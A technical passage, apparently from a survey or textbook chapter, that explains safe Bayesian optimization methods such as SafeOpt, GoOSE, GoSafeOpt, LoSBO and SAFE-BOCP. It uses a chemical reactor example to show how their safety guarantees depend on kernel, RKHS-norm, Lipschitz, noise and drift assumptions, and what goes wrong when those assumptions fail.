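Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a guarantee for SafeOpt with any number of safety margins. It assumes that the starting set is safe, that L is correct, that the measurement noise is limited, and that the performance and margin functions together have an RKHS norm of at most B. Under these assumptions, both of the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

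- Every experiment is safe on every margin.
- After n* experiments, the setting that the agent recommends performs within ε of the best setting in the reachable region.

The *reachable region* contains every setting the agent could ever certify by expanding step by step from the starting set. Its construction begins with the starting set and adds each setting that would pass the certification rule if the agent knew the margins in the current set to within ε, repeating until there are no more settings to add. In the reactor, with ε at 2 degrees, the region ends at a feed rate of about 5.85.

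The number n* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

n* / (β · γ) ≥ C · (|R| + 1) / ε²

Each term affects how long the search may take:

- β is the square of the multiplier on the standard deviation in the confidence intervals. The multiplier is B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where σ measures the noise and γ is computed from the experiments done so far. Rougher functions, noisier instruments and a smaller δ all widen the intervals, so the agent needs more experiments.
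- γ is the *information capacity*, the most that a given number of measurements could reveal about the functions. Each experiment measures performance and every margin, so γ rises when people add margins. It is low for smooth functions, because a result at one setting already reveals most of what there is to learn about its neighbors. On a finite list of settings, γ grows at most about as fast as the logarithm of the number of experiments, so the left side of the inequality eventually becomes large enough.
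- |R| is the number of settings in the reachable region, counted as if measurements were perfect. In the worst case, the certified set grows by one setting at a time, and the agent needs a new batch of measurements for each. The extra 1 allows for a final batch to find the best setting.
- ε is the accuracy. Halving it makes the right side four times as large.
- C equals 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²), which increases with the noise.

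In practice, n* is far too large to use as a plan. Suppose the reachable region has 50 settings, B is 1, δ is 5%, and both the noise and ε are a tenth of the model's initial standard deviation. The right side is then about 8,800. Even if γ were only 10, β would be about 6.2, and n* would exceed half a million. Yet when Berkenkamp and colleagues used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small drone, they found good settings in 30 experiments, none of them unsafe. The safety guarantee applies from the first experiment, so an agent that stops before n* loses only the assurance that it has found a nearly optimal setting.

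In the drone experiment, though, the researchers set the multiplier to 2 instead of using the theorem's value of β, because the theoretical intervals can be too cautious to be practical. They explain that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure in each experiment instead of in the whole series. If the model is right, a setting exactly at the edge of the certified set has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe with a multiplier of 2, and about a 0.13% chance with a multiplier of 3. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments near the edge would need a larger multiplier.

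SafeOpt can also run without L, certifying settings from the Gaussian process alone, as in the earlier reactor example with a length scale of 5. Berkenkamp and colleagues prefer this version in practice because a wrong L can make the search either too cautious or unsafe, and the kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness. This version keeps the safety guarantee, but it is difficult to prove that the agent will explore the whole reachable region. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) instead replaces L · |x − x′| with the bound on the RKHS norm times a distance computed from the kernel, so people supply one number instead of two.

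### Conditions the agent does not control

The reactor's cooling water may be warmer in summer, which the agent cannot control. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle such conditions by adding them to the model as *contexts*. The kernel treats two runs as similar only if both the settings and the contexts are similar. A run with water at 15 °C therefore provides strong evidence about the same feed rate at 16 °C but weak evidence at 25 °C.

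The guarantee still holds if we also assume that the agent can already certify at least one setting in every context that occurs. If the water reaches 25 °C and the agent has no certified feed rate for that temperature, the method cannot recommend a safe experiment. The paper suggests that the agent should then stop and ask an expert. The theorem also assumes that the model includes the relevant conditions. If nobody measures the water temperature, the agent will treat summer and winter runs as the same experiment.

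### Safe settings that SafeOpt cannot reach

The guarantee compares the agent only with the best setting in the reachable region, so an agent with no regret by that measure can still miss a much better safe setting outside it.

Suppose liquid flows through the reactor continuously. At very high feed rates it may leave before much of it has reacted, so the reactor runs cool again. Feed rates from 6.2 to 8.0 could then be unsafe, while those above 8.0 are safe and, because more liquid passes through, more productive. SafeOpt would never find these higher rates. If a rate of 7.0 is unsafe, the margin at any safe rate below it is less than L times the distance to 7.0, and so less than L times the distance to any rate above 8.0. A correct lower bound on that margin therefore cannot certify the higher rates, however precisely the agent measures the margin.

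*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. If the best safe setting is outside the region SafeOpt can reach from its starting set, SafeOpt will never find it. More experiments make the agent more certain about the reachable region but do not enlarge it. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that with a poorly chosen starting set and overly cautious parameters, the agent may settle on the best setting near where it began.

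Two safe regions can be separate or connected depending on which controls the agent may change. If the agent can also control the temperature of the reactor's jacket, it might cool the jacket until every feed rate is safe, raise the rate past 8.0, and then warm the jacket again. On a map of both controls, this path goes around the unsafe area. The simplest remedy may be to give the agent another control, or a second starting point if people know of a safe setting in the other region.

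### Expanding first and optimizing later

SafeOpt's rule of running the setting with the widest interval compares uncertainty about performance with uncertainty about safety, even though the two can have different units. In the reactor, the product interval at 5.0 is 12 kilograms wide and the margin interval is 14 degrees wide. Recording product in grams would make its interval 12,000 wide, and the agent would concentrate on product even though nothing in the reactor had changed. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the typical size of that quantity, but someone still has to decide what size is typical.

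*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the comparison with a two-stage method called StageOpt. The agent first runs only potential expanders until the certified set stops growing, then uses any standard method to look for the best performance inside that set. StageOpt relies on the same assumptions as SafeOpt, and someone also has to decide when to end the first stage.

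In simulations, Sui and colleagues ran StageOpt and SafeOpt for 100 experiments on 30 random combinations of performance and safety functions, with 10 starting points for each. They ended StageOpt's first stage when the certified set had not grown for 10 experiments, or after 80 experiments at most. StageOpt expanded the set at least as quickly as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner, though the difference was small with only one safety function. They also tested a method that limits the risk of each experiment separately. Matching a 10% limit over the whole series required a limit of 0.1% per experiment, which made the method so cautious that it missed the best setting.

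StageOpt makes sense if the laboratory can measure safety more easily than performance. For example, measuring a reactor's peak temperature might take a ten-minute run, while a full analysis of the product takes a day. The agent could then map the safe feed rates with short runs and analyze the product only in the second stage. The drawback is that the agent may map large regions that don't help it find the best setting.

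### Expanding only toward a useful setting

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, a method meant to avoid that waste. GoOSE works alongside an ordinary optimizer that doesn't account for safety. The agent keeps both the certified set and an optimistic set, which contains every setting that might still turn out to be reachable, judged by upper bounds instead of lower ones.

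The optimizer proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the agent has already certified it, the agent runs it. If not, the agent runs certified settings whose results could help certify the proposal, starting with those most likely to open a path toward it. It continues until it has certified the proposal or established that it cannot do so at the chosen accuracy, in which case it removes the proposal from the optimistic set and the optimizer proposes another.

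Suppose the reactor agent has certified feed rates up to 5.0 at every jacket temperature between 20 and 40 °C, and the optimizer proposes a rate of 5.6 at 30 °C. GoOSE tests rates near 5.0 at jacket temperatures near 30 °C. It does not test how cold the jacket can safely get, because the answer would not help certify the proposed point. SafeOpt and StageOpt may both run experiments to find out.

GoOSE can also account for the order of experiments. In some systems, the agent can reach a setting only by passing through others. GoOSE then certifies a setting only if the agent can get there and back through certified settings. This rules out settings that are safe in themselves but from which every next step might be unsafe.

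Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on 800 simulated maps in which an agent had to find a safe path to a goal. GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements to find its first path as a method that explores the whole safe region. In simulations of a Mars rover that had to avoid steep slopes, it needed 30% as many. A competing goal-directed method needed 38% as many in the rover simulations and required far less travel, but it is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

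GoOSE makes the same regularity assumptions as SafeOpt, and in the worst case it may still have to explore the whole reachable region. How many experiments it saves depends on the optimizer. If the optimizer keeps proposing settings that the agent cannot certify, the agent will use up experiments trying to certify them. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends goal-directed exploration to environments in which the same action can have different results.

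### Choosing the experiment that reveals most about safety

All of these methods value an experiment by the width of an interval, but an agent can be very uncertain about a setting and still learn little from testing it. If one of the reactor's thermometers is unreliable at high feed rates, the intervals there stay wide, and an agent that always chooses the setting with the widest interval will keep taking readings from which it learns almost nothing.

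Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, instead choose experiments by how much information they should give about safety. For each certified setting x and every other setting z, the agent calculates how much measuring at x should reduce its uncertainty about whether z is safe. This uncertainty is measured as *entropy*, which is 1 bit if z is as likely to be safe as unsafe, 0.47 bits if z has a 90% chance of being safe, and 0.08 bits if it has a 99% chance. An experiment that should move z from 50% to either 10% or 90% is therefore worth 0.53 bits. Refining the temperature estimate for a feed rate that is already 99% sure to be safe is worth at most 0.08 bits.

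The agent similarly calculates how much a measurement at x would reveal about the highest performance available. It then runs the setting with the largest gain of either kind. Both gains are amounts of information, so comparing them no longer depends on whether people record product in grams or kilograms.

The method certifies settings from the Gaussian process without a separate Lipschitz constant L, but it still needs a correct kernel and a bound on the RKHS norm. Bottero and colleagues prove that it eventually certifies the whole reachable region, which they define through the Gaussian process instead of a Lipschitz constant. The proof covers a finite list of settings, although the method also works when a control can take any value in a range. They report that it needed less data than earlier methods. It requires more computation because the agent has to search over x and z together,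 which doubles the number of dimensions in the search. The extra computation is worthwhile in a laboratory where each experiment takes hours and a calculation takes minutes.

### Crossing an unsafe gap with a backup

None of these changes lets the agent reach a separate safe region. To reach one, it has to run a setting it has not certified, which is safe only if the experiment is stopped before it does damage.

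GoSafeOpt, the method of Sukhija and colleagues, alternates between two phases. In the local phase, the agent works much as in SafeOpt, but it also records every state the system passes through during a safe run. A state is a full description of the system at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. If a controller kept the robot safe from some state onward, it will do so again from that state, however the robot got there. The agent can therefore use that controller as a backup from any state recorded in the run.

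In the global phase, the agent tries an uncertified setting and watches the state. It lets the experiment continue as long as some recorded state is close enough to guarantee a rescue:

ℓ(backup) ≥ Lₛ · (distance to the recorded state + largest possible movement before the next reading)

Here Lₛ limits how fast the margin can change as the state changes. Suppose the lower bound on the backup's margin is 10 degrees, Lₛ is 2 degrees per unit of distance, and the state can move by at most 1 unit between readings. The experiment may continue while the distance is 4 units or less, because 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. Beyond that, the agent switches to the backup and marks the setting as failed. If the run ends without a switch, the agent certifies the new setting and starts exploring around it.

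Sukhija and colleagues compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOpt on a simulated robot arm that had two separate safe regions. Over 20 runs of 200 experiments each, SafeOpt barely improved on its starting point, while GoSafeOpt found the other region and came very close to the best setting found by exhaustive search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's experiments were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. That is about four failures in 4,000 experiments. They occurred during local exploration, not while the agent was testing uncertified settings with a backup ready. In three runs of 50 experiments on a real arm, both methods were completely safe and GoSafeOpt found better settings.

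These results depend on assumptions that suit a robot arm better than a reactor. The agent must be able to measure the complete state many times a second, and someone must know how far the state can change between readings. The harm must depend on the worst moment of the run, as with a collision, and not on a total that builds up over time. Above all, the backup has to work. In a reactor, unreacted liquid can accumulate while the temperature still looks normal, and it will keep giving off heat after the pump stops. An agent that monitored only temperature would be missing part of the state and might switch to its backup too late. The agent has no time to intervene in an experiment that is over as soon as it starts, such as mixing two chemicals that may explode.

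### Too many controls

All of these methods become harder to use as the number of controls increases. With 20 possible values for each control, two controls give 400 settings and six give 64 million. SafeOpt has to compute bounds for every setting on its list before each experiment.

Each measurement also certifies a smaller share of the settings as the number of controls grows. Suppose each control is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and one measurement in the middle certifies every setting within a distance of 0.3. That is 60% of all settings with one control, 28% with two, and 0.4% with six. The agent therefore needs far more experiments to cover the same share, even if the margin is no rougher than before.

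Most ways around this search only part of the space at a time. Bottero and colleagues use LineBO, an existing method that explores low-dimensional slices of the space. SafeOptSwarm, which Sukhija and colleagues used as a comparison for tasks with three or four controls, avoids a fixed list of settings. But Bottero and colleagues note that the approach behind it is not guaranteed to explore the reachable region.

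Like GoSafeOpt, the earlier method GoSafe used backups to reach separate safe regions, but GoSafe had to explore the possible states as well as the settings, and it struggled when a state had more than three dimensions. GoSafeOpt collects its backups from runs that the agent makes anyway, so it could handle the robot arm's six-dimensional state. It doesn't make it easier to search over many controls, though, and the arm tests used at most four. An agent that adjusts the shares of 20 kinds of training data at once has a much larger space to search than in any of these experiments.

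## Which regularity assumptions the guarantees need, and what happens when they are wrong

The guarantees of SafeOpt and the methods built on it depend on a kernel that suits the safety margin, a correct bound B on the margin's RKHS norm, a correct Lipschitz constant L, a known limit on the measurement noise, and a margin that does not drift over time. If any of these assumptions is false, an agent can do every calculation correctly and still certify a setting as safe when it would rupture the reactor.

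### Whether the margin fits the kernel

Every kernel has a family of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are single bumps, each showing how similarity to one setting fades with distance. The others are sums of these bumps, some of them upside down, and the limits of such sums. SafeOpt's guarantee requires the true margin to belong to this family.

The margin cannot have features that are too sharp for the kernel. Suppose a second cooling pump switches on when the feed rate passes 5 liters per minute. The temperature curve then has a corner at 5, and a smooth kernel's family contains no functions with corners. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the example of a V-shaped function and three Matérn kernels, a common type of kernel that varies in smoothness. The function's norm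 is 1.53 under the roughest of the three and infinite under the other two, which means that it lies outside their families.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call this assumption harmless in most cases. Many kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, but a function that is close to a kernel's family need not belong to it. Membership also depends on the length scale, so a margin that belongs to the family for a length scale of 5 may not belong to the family for a length scale of 10.

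Fiedler and colleagues tested this kind of error on randomly generated functions. When the model used the right length scale but the wrong type of kernel, the results hardly changed. The agent performed worse when the length scale was a fifth of the true one, and ran unsafe experiments when it was four times the true one. The paper reports unsafe experiments in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. The overall rate can't be higher than the rate for the worst function, so at least one figure must be wrong.

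A chemist may be able to suggest a length scale from experience with similar reactors. In practice, software often fits it to the data during the search, which SafeOpt's guarantee does not cover. Fitting it this way is also risky, because an agent that has tested only a region where the margin changes slowly may fit a length scale that is too long. It would then certify too many settings as safe just as it is about to leave that region.

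### What the RKHS norm measures

If the margin is a sum of bumps with heights aᵢ centered on settings xᵢ, its RKHS norm is the square root of

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · aⱼ · k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k is the kernel. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3 if the kernel's own maximum is 1. A function that wiggles quickly needs large bumps of opposite sign that almost cancel, so its norm is high for its height.

The norm depends on the kernel as well as on the reactor, which makes B hard to supply. Wenzel and colleagues calculate that the same sine wave has a norm of about 4.5, 21 or 65 under their three kernels. An engineer can say how fast a reactor heats up, but Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns such knowledge into an upper bound, except in trivial cases.

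Measurements alone cannot provide an upper bound B on the norm either. In the small reactor example, the length scale is 5 milliliters per minute, the initial standard deviation is 10 degrees and measurements are exact. If the agent measures a margin of 12 degrees at a feed rate of 10, the lowest possible norm for a function in the family that fits this measurement is 1.2. A second measurement, of 8 degrees at a rate of 12, raises this minimum to 1.44, and a third, of 2 degrees at 13.5, raises it to 2.35. Each measurement increases the square of the minimum by the squared difference between the measured and predicted margins, counted in standard deviations of the prediction. The true norm must be at least 2.35, but it could be any number above that, because the margin might dip sharply between two tested rates or beyond the last one. To rule out a dip, the agent would have to test where it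 might be, and it needs B to know whether that test is safe.

### How B sets the width of the confidence intervals

Here β is the multiplier on the standard deviation in SafeOpt's confidence intervals, not its square as in the formula for n*. Fiedler and colleagues use a version that a computer can evaluate from the data:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

R limits the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and δ is the accepted chance that any interval is ever wrong. K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, and I is the identity matrix. The logarithm of the determinant grows as the experiments reveal more about the function.

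The second term allows for measurement noise, so β equals B when the instruments are perfect. B allows for everything the agent has not yet seen. In one of the paper's settings, B is 10, R and λ are both 0.01, and δ is 1%. After 20 experiments the second term is at most about 1, so β is at most about 11, and B accounts for 10 of that.

A larger B makes the agent safer and slower. In the small reactor, after the first measurement of 12 degrees at a feed rate of 10, the agent can certify rates up to 12.8 with a B of 2, 11.2 with a B of 5, and 10.3 with a B of 20. If the pump can change only in steps of 0.5, the agent with a B of 20 cannot take a single step, however many times it repeats its first experiment.

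### What happened when researchers used the wrong β

As far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the theoretical β with a shortcut, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They tested the most common shortcut, β = 2, in two ways.

In a test of the intervals alone, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10, and for each one 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. They gave the model the correct kernel and length scale. On average, the true function left its interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation of this rate across functions was 39 percentage points, so the intervals failed in most data sets for some functions and in almost none for others.

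They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average, so that part of the range was unsafe, and computed L from the true function and added 10%. Final performance is the margin by which the function's value at the recommended setting exceeded the threshold, as a share of the largest possible margin.

| Method | Exploration never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
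|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the shortcut, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function included an unsafe experiment. With a valid β and the true norm, no run did. When B was a quarter of the true norm, the worst function had 1,338 unsafe runs, although δ was 1%.

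The average for that last case, 0.859%, is below 1%, which could mislead someone who tests a method on many examples. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets the assumptions, because a laboratory has one reactor and does not know whether it is the worst case. Even on the worst function, about 71% of the runs with β = 2 were safe throughout, and a laboratory that had one of those runs would have had no reason to doubt its settings.

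Even with the correct B, exploration never started in 30% of runs, and doubling B raised this to 68%. People who do not know the norm therefore cannot simply choose a very large B to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows what counts as "very large" for a quantity with so little physical meaning.

The successful experiments with drones and robot arms show that a constant β can work well on a particular machine. The theorem does not cover these experiments, so they are evidence about the machines tested and not about a new reactor.

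### A Lipschitz constant that is too low

The Lipschitz constant L is easier to interpret than B, because it is a limit on how sensitive the temperature is to the feed rate. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest taking it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues caution that finding an upper bound on it is "not trivial" in practice.

Suppose the engineers in charge of the larger reactor mistakenly set L to 5 instead of 10. At a feed rate of 1.0 the margin is 32 degrees, with a lower bound of 30. The agent divides 30 by 5 and certifies every rate up to 7.0, but the true limit is about 6.2. If it runs the highest certified rate, as before, its second experiment overheats the reactor. At a rate of 7.0 the peak would be about 95 °C if the earlier trend continued, and much higher if the reaction ran away.

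A smaller error in L might do no damage. An L of 6 is also too low, because the margin falls by more than 6 degrees per liter between rates of 1.0 and 4.0, but the first step would end at 6.0, which happens to be safe. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that L is right.

Estimating L from experiments is circular in the same way as estimating B. The steepest slope between two tested settings shows only that L is at least that large. The slope that matters most is just beyond the edge of the certified set, where the agent has no data. A reactor that starts to run away, or a trained model that suddenly gains an ability, may change much faster there than anywhere the agent has tested.

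### Noise that the agent can measure, and noise that it cannot

The formula for β assumes that large measurement errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Of all the numbers the agent needs, R is the easiest to get from experiments, because the agent can estimate it without circular reasoning by running one safe setting many times and measuring how much the readings vary.

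Estimating a thermometer's noise by repeating a run can still mislead the agent. The thermometer may be noisier at high feed rates than at the rate where the agent tested it, and 50 repeats are unlikely to show a fault that occurs once in 1,000 readings. Repeats also can't detect an error that is the same every time. If the thermometer always reads 3 degrees too low, every margin below the temperature limit looks 3 degrees larger than it is, and more readings only make the agent more confident in the wrong value.

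*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* relaxes this assumption. Its method needs only a way to draw samples of the noise, not a formula for it, so it can handle noise with an unusual distribution. The method still assumes a known RKHS norm.

### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant alone

One repair is to stop using the Gaussian process for safety. Fiedler and colleagues call their version Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It needs L and a strict limit E on the size of any measurement error. After reading a margin y at setting x₀, the agent certifies x if

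y − E − L · |x − x₀| ≥ 0

The proof that every experiment is safe takes three steps:

1. The error is at most E, so the true margin at x₀ is at least y − E.
2. The margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the true margin at x is at least y − E − L · |x − x₀|.
3. The agent certifies x only if this number is zero or more, so x is safe. The starting set is safe by assumption, and every later experiment comes from the starting set or from a setting certified in this way.

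The argument doesn't use B, the kernel or δ. If L and E are right, the agent never runs an unsafe experiment. The agent still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to run, so a bad model can waste experiments but can't make them unsafe. People can therefore adjust β freely, even during the search.

In the table above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs and the best final performance. But the comparison favored LoSBO, because the researchers computed L from the true function, which no real agent could do. Stenger and colleagues note that some of LoSBO's developers have also used the Lipschitz approach to tune a steering controller for cars.

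LoSBO has other drawbacks. Its strict error limit, E, has to cover the largest error the instrument will ever make. If the reactor's thermometer can occasionally be wrong by 10 degrees, E must be 10, and exploration would normally stop at a feed rate of about 4.4, where the margin falls to 10 degrees. SafeOpt can narrow its interval by averaging many readings, but under LoSBO's rule, repeating a run helps only if the new reading is higher than all the earlier ones. Fiedler and colleagues also have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it could. They suspect it gets stuck in some unusual cases, though they found none in their experiments.

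Noise can also produce a negative reading for a setting whose true margin is just above zero, and the laboratory may then shut down over an accident that did not happen. The paper's remedy is to set E at twice the real limit, which avoids these false alarms but makes the agent more cautious.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another fix keeps the Gaussian process and tries to estimate B. The estimate must err on the high side, but measurements alone give only a lower bound, so it must also rely on something else.

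*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) trains a neural network on artificial functions whose norms are known. The network then predicts the unknown function's norm from how the model's norm has grown and how densely the agent has sampled. The agent also generates many random functions that pass through its measurements and differ elsewhere, and it requires B to be at least their average norm plus an allowance for having drawn only a limited number. This works if the true norm is no higher than the average norm of all the functions the generator could produce, which nobody can check.

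Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) take a stricter approach in the successor paper, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. At each step, they generate 1,000 random functions and sort them by norm. With their settings, the agent can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and take the next largest as B, unless the neural network's estimate is higher. They prove that with 99% confidence, B is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. They also prove a safety guarantee, which the earlier paper did not. However, the guaranteed probability that every experiment is safe is only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, because there is a 10% chance that B is too low and a 1% chance that the intervals fail even if B is high enough. SafeOpt guarantees 99% if B is known.

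The proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so choosing the generator means stating a prior belief about the reactor. In a test on 200 functions, the method set B too low only twice. But the researchers had built those functions from randomly placed bumps, much as the method builds its random functions, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a real reactor.

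The method did better than guessing B in the reported comparisons. On an artificial function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt ran unsafe experiments with a B of 1 and did not find the best setting in the time allowed with a B of 25. The new method found the best setting without running unsafe experiments. It also improved the controllers of six simulated machines without an unsafe run, and safely tuned a controller for balancing a real pendulum upright in 30 experiments.

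Part of the gain comes from estimating the norm separately in small regions around the tested settings. Unsafe regions are often the roughest. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a fixed number at every step. The state settles down if that number is 0.9999 and grows without limit if it is 1.0001. A single norm for the whole range has to cover that jump, which makes the agent too cautious in the calm region where it works. Local norms avoid this, provided each small region meets the same assumptions.

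In May 2026, Wenzel and colleagues published a method with a firmer mathematical basis. It samples a function on finer and finer grids and records the model's norm at each stage. For certain kernels, theory gives the rate at which this norm should approach the true one, so a curve fitted to the sequence can be used to estimate its limit. One version estimates the norm itself, and another estimates an upper bound on it. On functions whose norms the researchers could calculate, the estimated upper bound was always within 1% of the true norm, though in one case it was too low, by less than 0.01%. When they applied the estimate to a controller for a simulated chemical reactor, the resulting error bounds held at all 10,000 points they checked.

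The method does not resolve the circularity for an agent facing an unknown reactor, because it needs exact measurements on a dense grid across the whole range, including the unsafe part. The tests used up to 513 points for one control and 6,561 for two. The method also does not cover the squared exponential kernel, the bell-shaped kernel in the reactor examples. It suits a laboratory with a good simulation, where a rupture does no harm. The norm would then be right for the simulation, but people would still have to judge how much rougher the real reactor could be.

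### Accepting a set rate of unsafe experiments

SAFE-BOCP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs no assumptions about the margin but permits a share α of unsafe experiments. It uses *online conformal prediction*, a technique that widens or narrows a model's intervals according to how often the model has been wrong. The agent keeps a running score called the excess and updates it after every experiment:

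new excess = old excess + η · (u − α′)

Here u is 1 if the experiment was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets how strongly the agent reacts, and α′ is slightly lower than α. If the excess reaches 1, the agent may run only settings from the starting set. Below that, it chooses β so that a normally distributed value falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability equal to the excess. An excess of 0.9 gives a β of 1.6, and an excess of zero or less gives a β of 0.

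Suppose the agent plans 200 experiments with α at 10% and η at 2, which makes α′ about 9.3%. The excess starts at zero. One unsafe experiment raises it by 1.81, and each safe one lowers it by 0.19. After an unsafe first experiment, the next five must come from the starting set. β then starts at 1.6 and falls back to 0 by the eleventh experiment. From then until another experiment is unsafe, the agent relies on the model's best guess with no allowance for uncertainty.

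The excess can never rise far above 1, because at that point the agent runs only settings known to be safe. Every unsafe experiment raises the excess by a fixed amount, so limiting the excess also limits the number of unsafe experiments. This guarantee holds even if the kernel and the length scale are completely wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt when both used a length scale three times too long. They allowed up to 30% of SAFE-BOCP's 50 experiments to be unsafe, and it stayed within that limit throughout. SafeOpt is supposed to run no unsafe experiments, but its unsafe share was above 30% for a considerable part of the search. SAFE-BOCP also found better settings, reaching 97.5% of the best possible performance by the 20th experiment, while SafeOpt leveled off at 94.5%.

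To allow for noisy readings, the agent counts any margin below a threshold as a violation. For 25 experiments, normally distributed noise and a 10% chance of missing the target, the threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations above zero. If the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, any reading within 2.6 degrees of the limit counts as a violation. The laboratory therefore needs to know how the noise behaves, or have enough samples of it, but doesn't need to know anything about the margin.

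The method is unsuitable for a reactor that can explode, because it corrects β only after harm has happened and α cannot be set to zero.

### Margins that drift

All of these repairs assume that old measurements are still accurate, but in a real reactor, deposits build up on the cooling jacket and catalysts wear out. This drift is especially dangerous for the original SafeOpt, which never removes a setting from its certified set.

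Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, add a speed limit on drift. If the margin can change by at most D between one experiment and the next, the agent widens its old bounds by D at every step. It then certifies a setting x′ only if some certified setting x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| − D ≥ 0

If D is correct and SafeOpt's other assumptions hold, every experiment is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The certified set can now shrink as well as grow.

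Suppose the larger reactor can lose up to half a degree of margin a day, and the agent has lower bounds on the margin of 30, 5 and 2 degrees at feed rates of 1.0, 5.0 and 5.5. If it takes no new measurements, it must drop the 5.5 rate after four days, 5.0 after ten and 1.0 after sixty. The safe set is then empty and the algorithm stops. To keep a setting near the limit, the agent must keep testing it, even when it has nothing else to learn there.

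Li and colleagues found that their method was safer than SafeOpt on artificial problems and stayed safe in a case study of gas compressors. Their proof that it finds nearly the best setting covers only periods when the problem stops changing. Somebody also has to supply the number D, and there is a plausible limit for slow fouling but not for a pump that fails overnight.

Another approach, used in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), is a kernel that increases the uncertainty of each measurement as it ages. In the paper's tests on a drifting system, the agent violated no constraints, but it learned more slowly because it had to keep relearning what it had already learned.

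*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) avoids specifying a rate of drift. The agent compares each measurement with the model's prediction. If they differ by more than β standard deviations plus an allowance for noise, it concludes that the system has changed and starts again. Li and colleagues object that this trigger may miss a change. An agent that has been testing only low feed rates, where cooling matters little, would see nothing unusual while the safe limit fell.

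### How a failing assumption shows in the data

Several contradictions can reveal a wrong assumption before anything breaks, and an agent can check for them after every experiment.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Two readings differ by more than L times the distance plus 2E | L or E is too low |
| A reading falls outside its interval by more than noise can explain | B is too low, the length scale is too long, or the margin has drifted |
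| The lowest norm that fits the data is above B | B is too low |
| That norm keeps growing as the tested settings get closer together | The margin does not fit the kernel |
| Repeats of one setting move steadily in one direction | The margin is drifting |

The norm can show that the assumed B is too small even when each result looks normal by itself. In the small reactor, with exact measurements, intervals of two standard deviations are valid only if B is 2 or less. The third measurement, 2 degrees at a feed rate of 13.5, was inside its interval of 1.8 to 7.3. Yet the three results together require a norm of at least 2.35, so B cannot be 2, and the agent should not trust the certified set it based on that number.

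These checks work only where the agent has data, so the size of its steps matters. When the agent with L wrongly set to 5 jumped from a feed rate of 1.0 to 7.0, the accident was the first sign that L was wrong. If it had tested 4.0 first, it would have seen the margin fall from 32 degrees to 12. Even with an error of 2 degrees in each reading, the margin would have fallen by at least 16 degrees over 3 liters per minute, or 5.3 degrees per liter per minute, which is more than an L of 5 permits. Like the rule against skipping doses in drug trials, testing a few settings well inside the certified set requires extra experiments, but it can reveal a wrong assumption while the reactor is still safe.

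After a warning, the agent should return to its starting set, repeat a setting there to check for drift, and wait for people to decide which assumption failed. Raising B or L just enough to fit the new data is not sufficient, because the data still give only a lower bound on the value needed.

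## Spending a harm budget, and what caution costs

SafeOpt and its successors try to avoid every unsafe experiment, so the agent has to predict how a setting will behave before running it. If the only harm is lost performance, the agent can do without such predictions. It can build up a surplus by running the baseline, then spend it on experiments that may fail. Researchers call these methods *conservative bandits*.

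### How the budget works

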